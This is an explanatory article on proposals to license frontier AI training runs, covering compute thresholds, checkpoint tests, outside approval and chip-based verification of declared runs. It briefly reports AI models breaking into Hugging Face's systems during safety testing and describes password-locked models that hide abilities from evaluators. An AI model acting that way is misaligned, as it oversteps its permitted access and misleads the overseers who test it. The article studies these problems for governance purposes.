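# Licensing and outside approval of frontier AI training runs, including at intermediate checkpoints

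## What a training run is, and where a gate can stand

Proposals to license frontier AI training runs would require a developer to get permission from an outside body before starting a very large training run, and in some versions again at set points during the run. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity. An authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it, as aviation, drug and banking regulators do.

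No government is known to license training runs partway through. There are published proposals, voluntary commitments by companies, and laws that stop short of requiring approval. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a voluntary commitment, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows US state bills up to June 2026, reports that the strictest bills failed and milder ones that mirror industry practice became law. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026) that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to match the risks of frontier development.

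### One run, from booking to release

A hypothetical developer plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining over 90 days, then do about six weeks of reinforcement learning. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total measures the size of a run.

The developer first books a computing cluster, and by then it knows much about the planned run. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose at this stage: start and end dates, expected compute, data composition, the cluster's location and power source, security measures, and the expected capability level. The list also includes which internal and outside teams will test the model and how many weeks they will have. Belfield argues that companies already have all this information, so disclosing it would add little work, though he accepts that dates and compute are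 commercially sensitive.

Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a set of random numbers, called weights, and learns by predicting large amounts of data. Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which it can use to restart the run or check how training is going. An evaluator can test the checkpoint too, either while training is stopped until the result is known (a blocking test) or while training continues (a parallel test). The model keeps changing during a parallel test, so the result describes an earlier version. In the invented run, the results of a ten-day parallel test would be out of date by a ninth of pretraining.

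After pretraining, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills through post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can considerably change what a model can do without any change in pretraining compute. A model that passes a test at the end of pretraining therefore might not pass it after post-training.

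Staff then start using the model inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers as increasingly reliant on their own models for engineering and AI research. The developer may release the model to the public weeks or months later, or not at all.

A gate is a point that a run or a model may not pass until a named party agrees. In the hypothetical run, it could stand before training starts, at one or more checkpoints, or before the finished model goes into use, either inside the company or publicly. Internal use usually starts before public release, so a rule that mentions only release would let the company use the finished model internally before the gate applies.

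The law could require licences at these points in several ways. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the process into hardware, training and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train there and another to deploy. A single licence could also cover all three stages. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model, which would regulate training without stopping a run. Smith wants tests at regular intervals throughout training, and *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full approval scheme based on tests at checkpoints.

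### Deciding which runs count

Any such scheme needs a rule for telling large runs from ordinary ones before they start. The usual rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. A threshold on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that people often learn what a system can do only after training or even after deployment. Compute can be counted in advance, and it also tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance.

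10²⁶ FLOP is a recurring threshold. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill text from July, defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has "initiated the training" of a model above that size, so the definition applies from the start of training. The invented run passes 10²⁶ FLOP on day 30 of pretraining, so a duty that depended on compute already used would start a month late.

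Thresholds also become less effective over time. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so a run below the threshold is more likely to produce a dangerous model each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this erosion as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain training. One remedy is to lower the threshold by formula as models improve on standard benchmarks. A harder gap to close is that a developer can publish the weights of a model below the threshold, and somebody else can then train it past the threshold.

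### Notice, test, permission, order

"Oversight" can mean four different powers, which debates about licensing often confuse. A duty to notify requires the developer to tell an authority that a run is coming, which gives the authority time to prepare but no say in the run. A duty to undergo a test produces evidence about the model, which may or may not oblige anyone to act. Under a permission requirement, the run waits until the authority agrees. Under a power to order a stop, the run proceeds until the authority intervenes. A slow regulator therefore delays the developer under a permission requirement but lets the run continue under a power to stop it.

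Belfield arranges these powers in stages that a government might adopt over time. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would also submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually regulators might approve particular runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and companies would have to halt runs that broke the rules.

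A rule can also move up the sequence while keeping its name. The James Madison Institute, a think tank critical of government vetting, says that China's algorithm registry began as a light duty after deployment and became a licensing regime when officials started to withhold approval. The institute is arguing against American pre-release review, but the mechanism it describes is plausible for any registry that can refuse an entry. In the United States, ARI calls the administration's June 2026 interventions against the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI "de facto" licensing, as they came without a licensing law.

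Six questions bring out what a particular scheme amounts to:

- Who decides?
- When, measured against the stages of the run?
- On what evidence?
- With what access to the model, to internal records and to staff?
- By what deadline?
- What happens if the deadline passes without a result?

The last two can decide whether a gate exists at all, though they look administrative. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law requiring an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, before a model's release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. She concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allow. Anthropic's proposal eight days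 later also includes a mandatory test, but would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail. Both plans concern deployment rather than the training run.

### The argument for licensing development

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest early case for extending regulation back to training. The white paper's contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not imply endorsement of every claim. They start with the usual form of licensing, in which a developer needs approval before wide deployment, much as a drug needs approval before sale, and ask whether it would be enough for a model capable of large-scale harm.

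The paper gives several reasons to doubt that licensing deployment would be enough. Thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before the developer deploys it. Developers also use models on a small scale well before release, with hired testers and their own staff, which blurs the line between development and deployment. And a company might never release a model but keep it to produce inventions to sell, in which case a deployment licence would not cover it. The paper adds that power over development would help a regulator see what is coming and update its rules.

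The proposed conditions for a development licence are fairly modest. A developer might have to protect its weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess risks before each new run. Under the proposed safety standards, developers should also test for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it. According to a footnote, it may be sensible to require these assessments partway through training, in case a dangerous capability emerges and then spreads or grows stronger. Before a run, developers should use small-scale experiments to predict what the model will be able to do, and might schedule more frequent evaluation checkpoints in response. None of these testing duties requires developers to wait for an authority's approval before continuing training.

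Two American precedents support requiring approval for training runs. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for research, because test flights put others at risk. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection. Both regimes regulate an object already known to be hazardous. A half-trained model may or may not be hazardous, so the strength of the analogy depends on how reliably its hazards can be assessed.

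Anderljung and colleagues write that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other regulatory approaches look inadequate. Applied to the systems of 2023, licensing could have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risk. They also warn that rules could become fixed too early, regulators could lack the expertise to judge, power could concentrate in the few companies that hold licences, and governments could abuse the power to refuse them. Companies might also move abroad. In response, Anderljung and colleagues suggest regulating which models people in a country may use, wherever the developer is based. This fits a gate at release better than a gate on training, because a run in another country would be finished before the rule applied to it.

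### A gate at the start alone

Checkpoint reviews would be unnecessary if a regulator could know at the start of a training run what the model would be able to do. Developers can forecast training loss, roughly the model's error rate on its prediction task, because it falls predictably with more compute and data, but particular abilities are harder to predict. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no rigorous method existed for telling in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities.

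Later research has narrowed the problem but not removed it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a trend seen in one experimental setting may vanish in another, though it limits this claim to current practice and says better techniques may help. But work reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that, in controlled settings, accuracy on tasks often follows a simple curve as training compute increases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

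Forecasting across a factor of four in compute is useful, but the range is short. For the invented run, the forecast would need earlier models trained with at least 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the method holds at that scale at all, and it would still have to allow for what reinforcement learning adds. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more broadly that many assumptions behind evaluations and forecasts cannot yet be well justified, and they want regulation to make developers state those assumptions openly.

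A starting gate still has uses. A regulator can check on day one whether the cluster is secure and whether evaluators have been promised enough time, because those are facts about the plan. The gate is weaker for judging capability, which has to be forecast before the run. If developers' forecasts regularly matched the results, that would be evidence against this weakness.

### A gate at release alone

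The opposite arrangement is to test the finished model, when there is most to measure. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that this is too late to prevent some harms. These include theft of the weights, misuse by the developer's own employees, and models pursuing unintended goals during internal use or even during training. METR says that testing before release suits products that endanger their customers, whereas a powerful model can endanger the public before it is released.

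METR also points out that a company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from public access or stopping internal use, but that after a training run is stopped, the weights still exist and can be stolen. Weights are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* puts those of the largest open models at around one terabyte and notes that ordinary training already makes many copies across many chips. It concludes that governments will find it much easier to restrain training than the use of an existing model.

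It is less certain how much importance to give the risk of theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Incidents before release are better documented. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. The incident supports METR's point about timing and also shows that harm can occur during testing itself.

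Few rules have covered this interval. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* said policymakers still lacked the visibility to measure or govern the risks of that use.

However, METR asks for earlier tests, better forecasts, stronger security and more disclosure rather than a licence, and it still considers testing before release necessary. At a minimum, it wants dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use. A gate at that point would address much of METR's list without interrupting training. It would not prevent the theft of a checkpoint or misbehaviour during the run, so the case for stopping a run partway depends largely on how serious those two dangers prove to be.

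## A full licensing design with tests at checkpoints

*Certified Safe* describes in detail how a government could approve frontier models, from the first plans to the years after release. Cole Salvador published it in August 2024, when he was a Harvard undergraduate. He took most of the procedure from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft, and some from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He places his hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration, in the Department of Energy, though he thinks the design would work equally well in another body, new or existing.

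A developer would need two main permissions, one to start training and one to use the finished model. During training, it would test the model at checkpoints and compare the results with predictions it had made before the run. A board could pause training if the results differed enough from the predictions.

### Applying for permission to train

The scheme covers any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting pretraining and later fine-tuning together. Because the rule is based on planned compute, the invented run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be covered before it began. The threshold is deliberately flexible, so the agency could also include a run slightly below it, or a smaller run with an unfamiliar architecture or unusual projected capabilities. This makes it harder to avoid approval by staying just below the threshold, but a developer planning a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could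 not be sure whether it needed approval.

The developer first contacts the agency informally, while still choosing its design. They discuss which features they expect they can show to be safe, and begin to negotiate a timetable. This phase ends when the developer reports how much compute it plans to use.

The agency then appoints a board for any project of significant size. The board includes independent machine-learning experts and senior agency staff, and it can call in consultants. It decides how closely to follow the project based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to deploy the model.

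The developer's main task at this point is the Training Authorization Application, which has five parts:

- the model's architecture and training data, and the setting in which the developer plans to use it;
- a timeline that gives the number of operations for each stage of training, including reinforcement learning;
- estimates of what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints;
- safety measures that will be in place when training starts, with a margin in case the model turns out somewhat more capable than expected;
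- data centres with enough security for a model of that value, and similar protection for any other place that holds the weights.

The board can inspect sites, request information and bring in outside experts to check these claims. Once the board is satisfied, the agency issues a Training Authorization that fixes the compute, the timetable, the permitted data centres and the safety measures. The developer notifies the agency and starts the run.

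*Certified Safe* sets deadlines for the developer, and missing them may delay the final certificate, but it sets none for the agency. The history of drug law suggests that this omission matters. In 1938 Congress let companies sell a new drug unless the FDA refused it as unsafe within 60 days. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA's approval before sale, so a late decision no longer let a drug onto the market. Salvador's agency would also keep its veto however long it took to decide, and the developer would bear the cost of waiting, perhaps with a booked cluster sitting idle.

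### Forecasting each checkpoint

Salvador calls the third part of the application checkpoint capability estimation and presents it as a new method of oversight. Before training, the developer predicts how well the model will perform at a series of checkpoints, for example on standard benchmarks, and gives a tolerance range for each prediction. The developer has to justify the numbers to the agency using scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of compute and data used to train it), results from earlier models, or the expected effect of a new architecture.

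During training, the developer tests each checkpoint and compares the score with the forecast. The run is on course if the measured score *s* differs from the forecast *p* by no more than the tolerance *t*.

If a model's test results differ from the developer's forecast, the developer must first revise its forecasts for the remaining checkpoints, but the difference alone does not stop the run. The developer does not have to explain the difference, which may be impossible. It can regain the agency's confidence by making later forecasts that prove right or by showing that the new abilities are no cause for concern. If the revised forecasts predict a much more capable model than the board approved, the developer must strengthen its safety and security measures. The board can also pause training if it concludes that it probably would not have approved the run based on the revised forecasts.

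*Certified Safe* gives an example of an extreme case in which the board may pause a training run. A third of the way through training, the model already matches the best existing systems, and the developer expects it to improve substantially more.

The example has no numbers, so suppose that in the invented 90-day run, the best existing model scores 62 out of 100 on a benchmark. The developer has forecast scores of 45 at day 30, 58 at day 60 and 66 at day 90, each within 5 points. At day 30, after 10²⁶ FLOP, the checkpoint scores 63, which is 13 points above the top of the forecast range. The developer raises its day 90 forecast to 80, and the board has grounds for a pause. A score of 52 would also have been above the range, but it might have led only to a new day 90 forecast of about 70 and a security review.

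The developer has reasons to forecast accurately, since an estimate that is too high commits it to unnecessary security and one that is too low risks a pause. But these consequences are unlikely to be equally bad. If a pause would leave a large cluster idle, a cautious developer might prefer to pay for extra security, and so forecast high or ask for a wide range. Salvador would accept wide ranges for especially novel models, provided the developer adjusts its estimates during training. Those models are also the most likely to surprise their developers, so wide ranges would weaken the check on the models that most need it.

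The comparison also detects only departures from the forecast. A run that reached a dangerous capability on schedule would pass, and the public's protection would then depend on the precautions the board had required for a model of that level. For abilities that the forecasts miss, Salvador's suggestions include running small tests very often, medium-sized tests less often and the full set at regular intervals, so that a sudden jump is noticed early.

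At a checkpoint, the board can order the run to stop, but the run does not need the board's approval to continue. If the board took three weeks to consider the score of 63, the invented run would be at day 51 when the board decided. Requiring approval at each checkpoint would prevent this but also delay runs that were going as planned.

### Who tests the checkpoints

In *Certified Safe*, the developer runs the checkpoint tests itself, using elicitation to bring out the model's full ability. Agency staff compare the results with the forecasts. They also inspect the sites during training to check that the required precautions are in use and that the run's scale, data and operations match the application. Salvador considers undeclared runs fairly easy to find because few data centres can host training on this scale.

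Relying on a developer's own tests gives it a chance to cheat. Salvador's main example is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. The company gave regulators false explanations until an employee defied instructions and told them the truth. An AI developer could hide results by using the "password-locked" models that researchers have described, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. It might also test only the major checkpoints to save money. Salvador proposes protection and rewards for whistleblowers, but says it is still unclear how serious a problem false results would be.

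Alternatively, state or international inspectors could test the checkpoints, with a fixed share of the run's compute budget reserved for their work. In the invented run, 1% would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer fell behind schedule, it could not cut the testing budget, and larger runs would automatically get more testing.

Inspectors would still need the skill to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. If they lacked it, the model would score too low and the run would look safer than it was. Hiring could be difficult. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with around 9% of all PhD holders. Salvador's design needs fewer specialists because the developer does much of the work, though he allows for versions in which the regulator runs the checkpoint tests. A mixed arrangement also seems possible, with the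 developer testing every checkpoint and inspectors repeating the tests on a few of them without notice.

### Permission to use the finished model

The agency and the developer prepare for the second approval during training. The agency leads work on the Certification Basis, a list of requirements the model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. Preparing this early saves time and lets the agency take checkpoint results into account in the list. For example, if the tests suggest that the model will be able to use the internet on its own, the agency might also require it to respect the files websites use to restrict automated visitors.

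Aviation has had decades to develop such lists. One FAA rule requires a two-engine aeroplane to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* does not attempt an equivalent list for AI. Salvador asks that each requirement be specific and testable, and that the full list be enough to establish that the model is ready for use.

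After training, the developer carries out the experiments and submits results as they become available. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without saying in advance which ones. It can also run tests that the developer has never seen. If the model does not meet a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence. If it does not, the developer can either change the model, which means repeating a large sample of the earlier tests, or apply for a narrower use that the requirement does not cover.

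If the board approves the model, the agency issues a deployment card that lists the permitted uses. All other deployment is illegal, even inside the company, so the developer cannot use the model internally while it waits for permission to release it. This ban would be hard to enforce, because a developer could secretly copy a newly trained model for its engineers, or get approval for one model and deploy another.

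Salvador calls unapproved deployment one of five "deep" challenges, which need significant further work if his scheme is to succeed. The others are writing a complete list of requirements, showing that a model meets them, keeping the compute threshold useful, and limiting how much the scheme delays American developers. He is less worried about the burden on small companies, since few could afford a training run above the threshold and subsidies could help those that undertook one.

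Oversight continues after approval. The agency and the developer repeat capability tests with the latest elicitation techniques, because a new technique can make an old model more capable. The developer reports incidents and tells the agency before fine-tuning the model to correct a problem. Inspectors check that the developer is keeping to the conditions, and the agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate.

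### How well the drug analogy works

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) examines whether FDA-style approval suits frontier AI. Carpenter has also written a history of the FDA's power over medicines. In approval regulation, as he and Ezell define it, the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether it can go ahead.

The two powers reinforce each other. The regulator's standard for launching a product is probably higher than the company's, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. The regulator can set detailed rules for these tests because the company cannot sell the product without doing them. Most of the cost of drug approval therefore comes from the experiments rather than the decision. Drug companies also want a good reputation with the regulator, because much of their future profit depends on products they have yet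 to submit. *Certified Safe* argues that reputation would matter in AI too, because newer models overtake a leading one within about a year, and a developer caught cheating could lose its place while it waited for its next approval.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the system works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and the company behind it, knows most of the harms to look for, and can see when a trial takes place. They doubt that AI yet meets these conditions.

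The first difficulty is that an AI model is a less fixed product than a drug. A drug is a particular molecule, and doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. Developers and users can alter a model by fine-tuning it, or give it new abilities with the software they build around it. It is then unclear whether they have made a new product and how far evidence about the old version still applies.

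*Certified Safe* addresses part of this problem by proposing to require notice of later changes, and further tests if the changes are significant. The tests before approval also have to reflect what users will be able to do. For example, if the developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators should consider fine-tuning the model to see what it can be made to do. These measures are more useful when the developer keeps control of the model. Once the weights are public, many people can modify them, and Carpenter and Ezell note that these users would usually lack the expertise and organisation to test and report as a developer can.

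A deeper difficulty is that the harms themselves are uncertain. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for so long that regulators know how to measure it and estimate its probability. An AI regulator may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. It may not even be able to list them. Carpenter and Ezell compare testing AI models to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. The stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Evaluators who attack a model to find its weaknesses similarly tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

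*Certified Safe* largely accepts this objection. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001, and Salvador agrees that nobody could make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. He replies that approval may not need exact probabilities. The regulator could set an upper limit on acceptable risk and require developers to reduce the risk as far below it as is reasonably practicable. He would also use public comments and commissioned studies to find harms missing from the list. This approach would help with harms that people can describe but not quantify, but much less with harms that nobody has thought of. Salvador says that writing a complete list may be the most threatening challenge.

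A model can also pose risks before it is ready for approval. An abandoned drug usually sits on a shelf, but thieves can take and use an abandoned model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, some later modifications and the operation of large data centres should need approval too. Here their criticism of a simple FDA analogy supports a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, where permission to train depends on security. Yet Salvador suggests that a first version might require approval only before deployment and add the training stage once models became more attractive to thieves. Until then, the scheme would lack the security check that addresses theft before deployment.

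Even established regulators have trouble enforcing their conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. They also note that American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would begin without the standard records and compliance departments that bank examiners rely on.

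Carpenter and Ezell say their argument is not "an impossibility result", and that policy or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions. One condition partly exists already, because frontier training costs so much that few companies can do it, and cloud providers can observe the demand for computing power.

A fixed threshold would gradually weaken this advantage. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities implied by 10²⁶ FLOP will fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, and to less than $100,000 before 2030. The agency would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to cover dangerous models that were cheaper to train. As a compromise, Salvador suggests a series of thresholds, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top. This would reduce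 the workload, though the agency would still have to decide which cheap models were dangerous enough to need full certification.

### Introducing a licence in steps

The first of Belfield's four phases moves in steps from notice to advance approval, which would let the authority build up to a licence. Like Salvador's application, the risk assessment would cover expected capabilities, information security, and plans for evaluation. Independent assessors could comment on the developer's document or carry out the assessment themselves.

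This order would let the authority compare several years of forecasts with actual results before it had to refuse a run based on a forecast. If the forecasts proved unreliable, it could put more weight on tests during training or demand larger safety margins. But during the years when the authority only received notices, it could not stop a run that worried it. A law could reduce this problem by giving the authority an emergency power to pause training during those years and adding routine approval later.

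Belfield's other phases cover security, data-centre audits and release, and in each the duties start light and become stricter over time. Developers would first describe their security and later have to meet set standards. They would first share their own safety tests, then accept independent ones, and eventually might need permission to release the model. Belfield lists release last of the four phases, whereas Salvador suggests approval before deployment could come first. The better order depends partly on whether the theft of models or the misuse of released ones is the more urgent danger.

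Belfield also proposes enforcing the rules before a run starts. Advanced AI chips are scarce, so a government could refuse to let a developer accumulate large numbers of them unless the developer accepted oversight. Inspectors would then have less need to catch a forbidden run in progress. But losing access to chips over one training run would be a severe penalty, since the developer might be unable to continue its other work.

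### One licence or several

Smith divides licensing into hardware, training and deployment, which leaves a legislature to decide how closely to link the permissions. *Certified Safe* keeps them separate but makes each depend on the one before. The agency certifies data centres for models that need a given level of security, the Training Authorization names the data centres the developer may use, and only a model from an approved run can go forward for deployment. If a data centre lost its certificate, a developer training there would presumably have to move the run or stop, even if the developer had broken no rule.

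A single licence would be simpler to administer, but the authority might hesitate to withdraw it for a minor breach, because the developer would lose all its permissions at once. With separate licences, the authority could suspend permission to deploy one model while the developer continued to train another.

Conditions can apply to the company or to a single training run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest conditions such as protecting weights and keeping a register of incidents, which suit a licence that a company holds for years. *Certified Safe* sets conditions for one run and specifies its compute, timetable and sites. Inspectors can check these precise conditions more easily, but training plans change. If the hypothetical developer decided after 80 days to continue to day 100, it would have to stop on day 90 unless the agency amended the permission in time. The law could allow small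 extensions without a new application, as long as the checkpoint results stayed within their ranges.

In Salvador's scheme, one agency grants all these permissions. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected in 2026 that a single licensing body would have too wide a scope and too much power. Parts of *Certified Safe* are open to this criticism. The requirements for deployment could cover risks ranging from bias and misinformation to military and existential threats. The agency would lead the drafting of those requirements and then judge whether a model met them, and its board could pause training at its discretion. Salvador describes no procedure for appealing a pause.

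A defender of the scheme could reply that it applies only to the largest models and that independent experts sit on the board. Congress could also narrow its scope fairly easily by limiting the requirements to a short list of catastrophic harms and leaving bias, for instance, to the agencies that already handle discrimination.

The agency's power is harder to reduce, since its veto is the main reason developers take the tests seriously. One option is to divide the work among private regulators paid by developers and supervised by the government. *Certified Safe* rejects this on the grounds that a few projects a year could not support a competitive market, and that small private firms should not hold such sensitive information about models. Another option is a right of appeal to a court or an independent panel. The law would then have to say whether training could continue during the appeal.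 Allowing it to continue might let a developer finish the run before the appeal was decided, while pausing it would delay even a developer that won.

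## Checking a declared training run against its saved checkpoints

An authority that licenses a training run needs to know that the developer is not secretly training another model, and that the checkpoint given to evaluators comes from the approved run. Otherwise, a developer could pass every test with a weaker model trained for the evaluators while continuing to train the real one. Under Salvador's proposal, inspectors would compare the run's scale and data with the application, but the records they check could match the application and still be false.

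*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the task similarly. A verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing power are what the developer says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A developer who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be noticed, so a perfect check on the declared run achieves little if secret training elsewhere is easy.

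Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check both in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. He wrote it for governments enforcing rules at home and for countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

### From chip to checkpoint

Shavit's scheme depends on a directory of who owns specialised AI chips. Few companies make them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its buyer and record later sales. The verifier uses the directory to see which chips exist and who must account for them. The directory works only if nobody can build up a large stock of unlisted chips and inspectors can confirm that a listed chip is where its owner says it is.

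From time to time, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) saves a trace of the weights in the chip's memory. The trace can be a hash, a short code calculated from the weights. An inspector cannot work out the weights from the hash, but can use it to catch a developer who later presents different weights as the ones that produced it. The trace shows that the chip held particular weights, provided the developer cannot alter the firmware or tamper with the chip.

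During the run, the developer keeps a training transcript containing the checkpoints, the training data and its order, and the settings needed to repeat the training. The inspectors then read the traces from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each trace to a declared run or a declared model in use. A trace without a match is evidence of undeclared work.

A match shows that the checkpoint existed, but the developer could still have given a false account of how it was trained. To test that account, the verifier picks some stretches of the transcript, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training with the declared data, and checks whether this produces the next checkpoint. The transcript also has to start from random weights, or from a model with a verified transcript of its own. Otherwise the developer could hide an earlier run by starting from the weights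 it produced.

The developer and the verifier both need to trust the computers that repeat the training. The developer will not want the verifier to copy its weights, and the verifier will not accept results from a machine the developer could have rigged. Shavit proposes using a separate cluster that both sides trust.

An evaluator who receives the weights can calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the transcript. If the evaluator can only send the model questions, they need another way to know which model is answering. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes confidential computing, which is already available on some chips. It can prove that the expected model is loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code, but the evaluator has to trust the company that designed and made the chip.

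### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a company secretly uses 5% of its chips for an undeclared run, and inspecting any of those chips would reveal it. A randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of showing nothing, so the chance that 60 chips all show nothing is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Inspecting 60 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of revealing the run. The same 60 inspections would work for 10,000 chips or a million, because the result depends on the share of chips used for the run.

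Inspectors must check more chips when the run used a smaller share of them. For the same confidence, they would need to check 299 chips if the run used 1% of them, and about 3,000 if it used 0.1%. Missing traces also lower the chance of finding the run. If only half the chips in the 5% run had kept a usable trace, inspectors who checked 60 chips would find the run 78% of the time.

A very large run is hard to hide among other work. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 96,000 chips for its 90 days. That is nearly a fifth of the chips in a company with 500,000, so 14 inspections would be enough for 95% confidence. The company could spread the run over a year and use about 5% of its chips, but inspectors would then have four times as long to find it.

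Sampling also reduces the computation needed to repeat the training. Suppose the transcript has 10,000 equal stretches and the developer has falsified 5% of them. Repeating 60 would again find at least one falsified stretch with 95% probability. Those 60 stretches are 0.6% of the invented run, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 1,000 of the same chips about 52 days and 10,000 chips about five. Fifty-two days is too long to wait at a day-30 gate, so a verifier with a small cluster would have to start replaying early in the run and accept a smaller sample at each checkpoint.

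### Repeating the training

Recent work has turned the replay step into working procedures, though not for frontier models. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist saves checkpoints during training and publishes a combined hash of them after each pass through the data. A random draw after publication decides which stretches of training the verifier will repeat, so the scientist cannot prepare honest records for those stretches alone. The scientist can delete the checkpoints from the other stretches, which keeps storage manageable. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar random audit for companies that train models for paying customers, and the company is paid only if every sampled stretch passes.

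Neither procedure requires an exact match. Small differences in how chips carry out and round calculations can add up, so an honest repeat of the training may end with slightly different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a mismatch between hashes therefore proves nothing. *SciCheck* instead measures the distance between the repeated and declared weights, relative to how far the weights moved during that stretch of training.

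A dishonest developer could try to exploit a tolerance by designing data or code that passes the replay while hiding what the training really did. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved research problems. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* says that statistical checks on repeated training are promising but do not yet exist at the scale of frontier runs.

In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it followed a stated training procedure without revealing the data or weights, and no one would have to repeat any of the training to check. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says that proving training is much harder than proving that a finished model produced an answer, and that the methods have yet to scale beyond toy examples.

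### Chips outside the directory

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require approval before training, and three of those also include some form of replay or cryptographic proof. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous models come to need much less compute, but they think governments could still monitor known facilities and track new chips.

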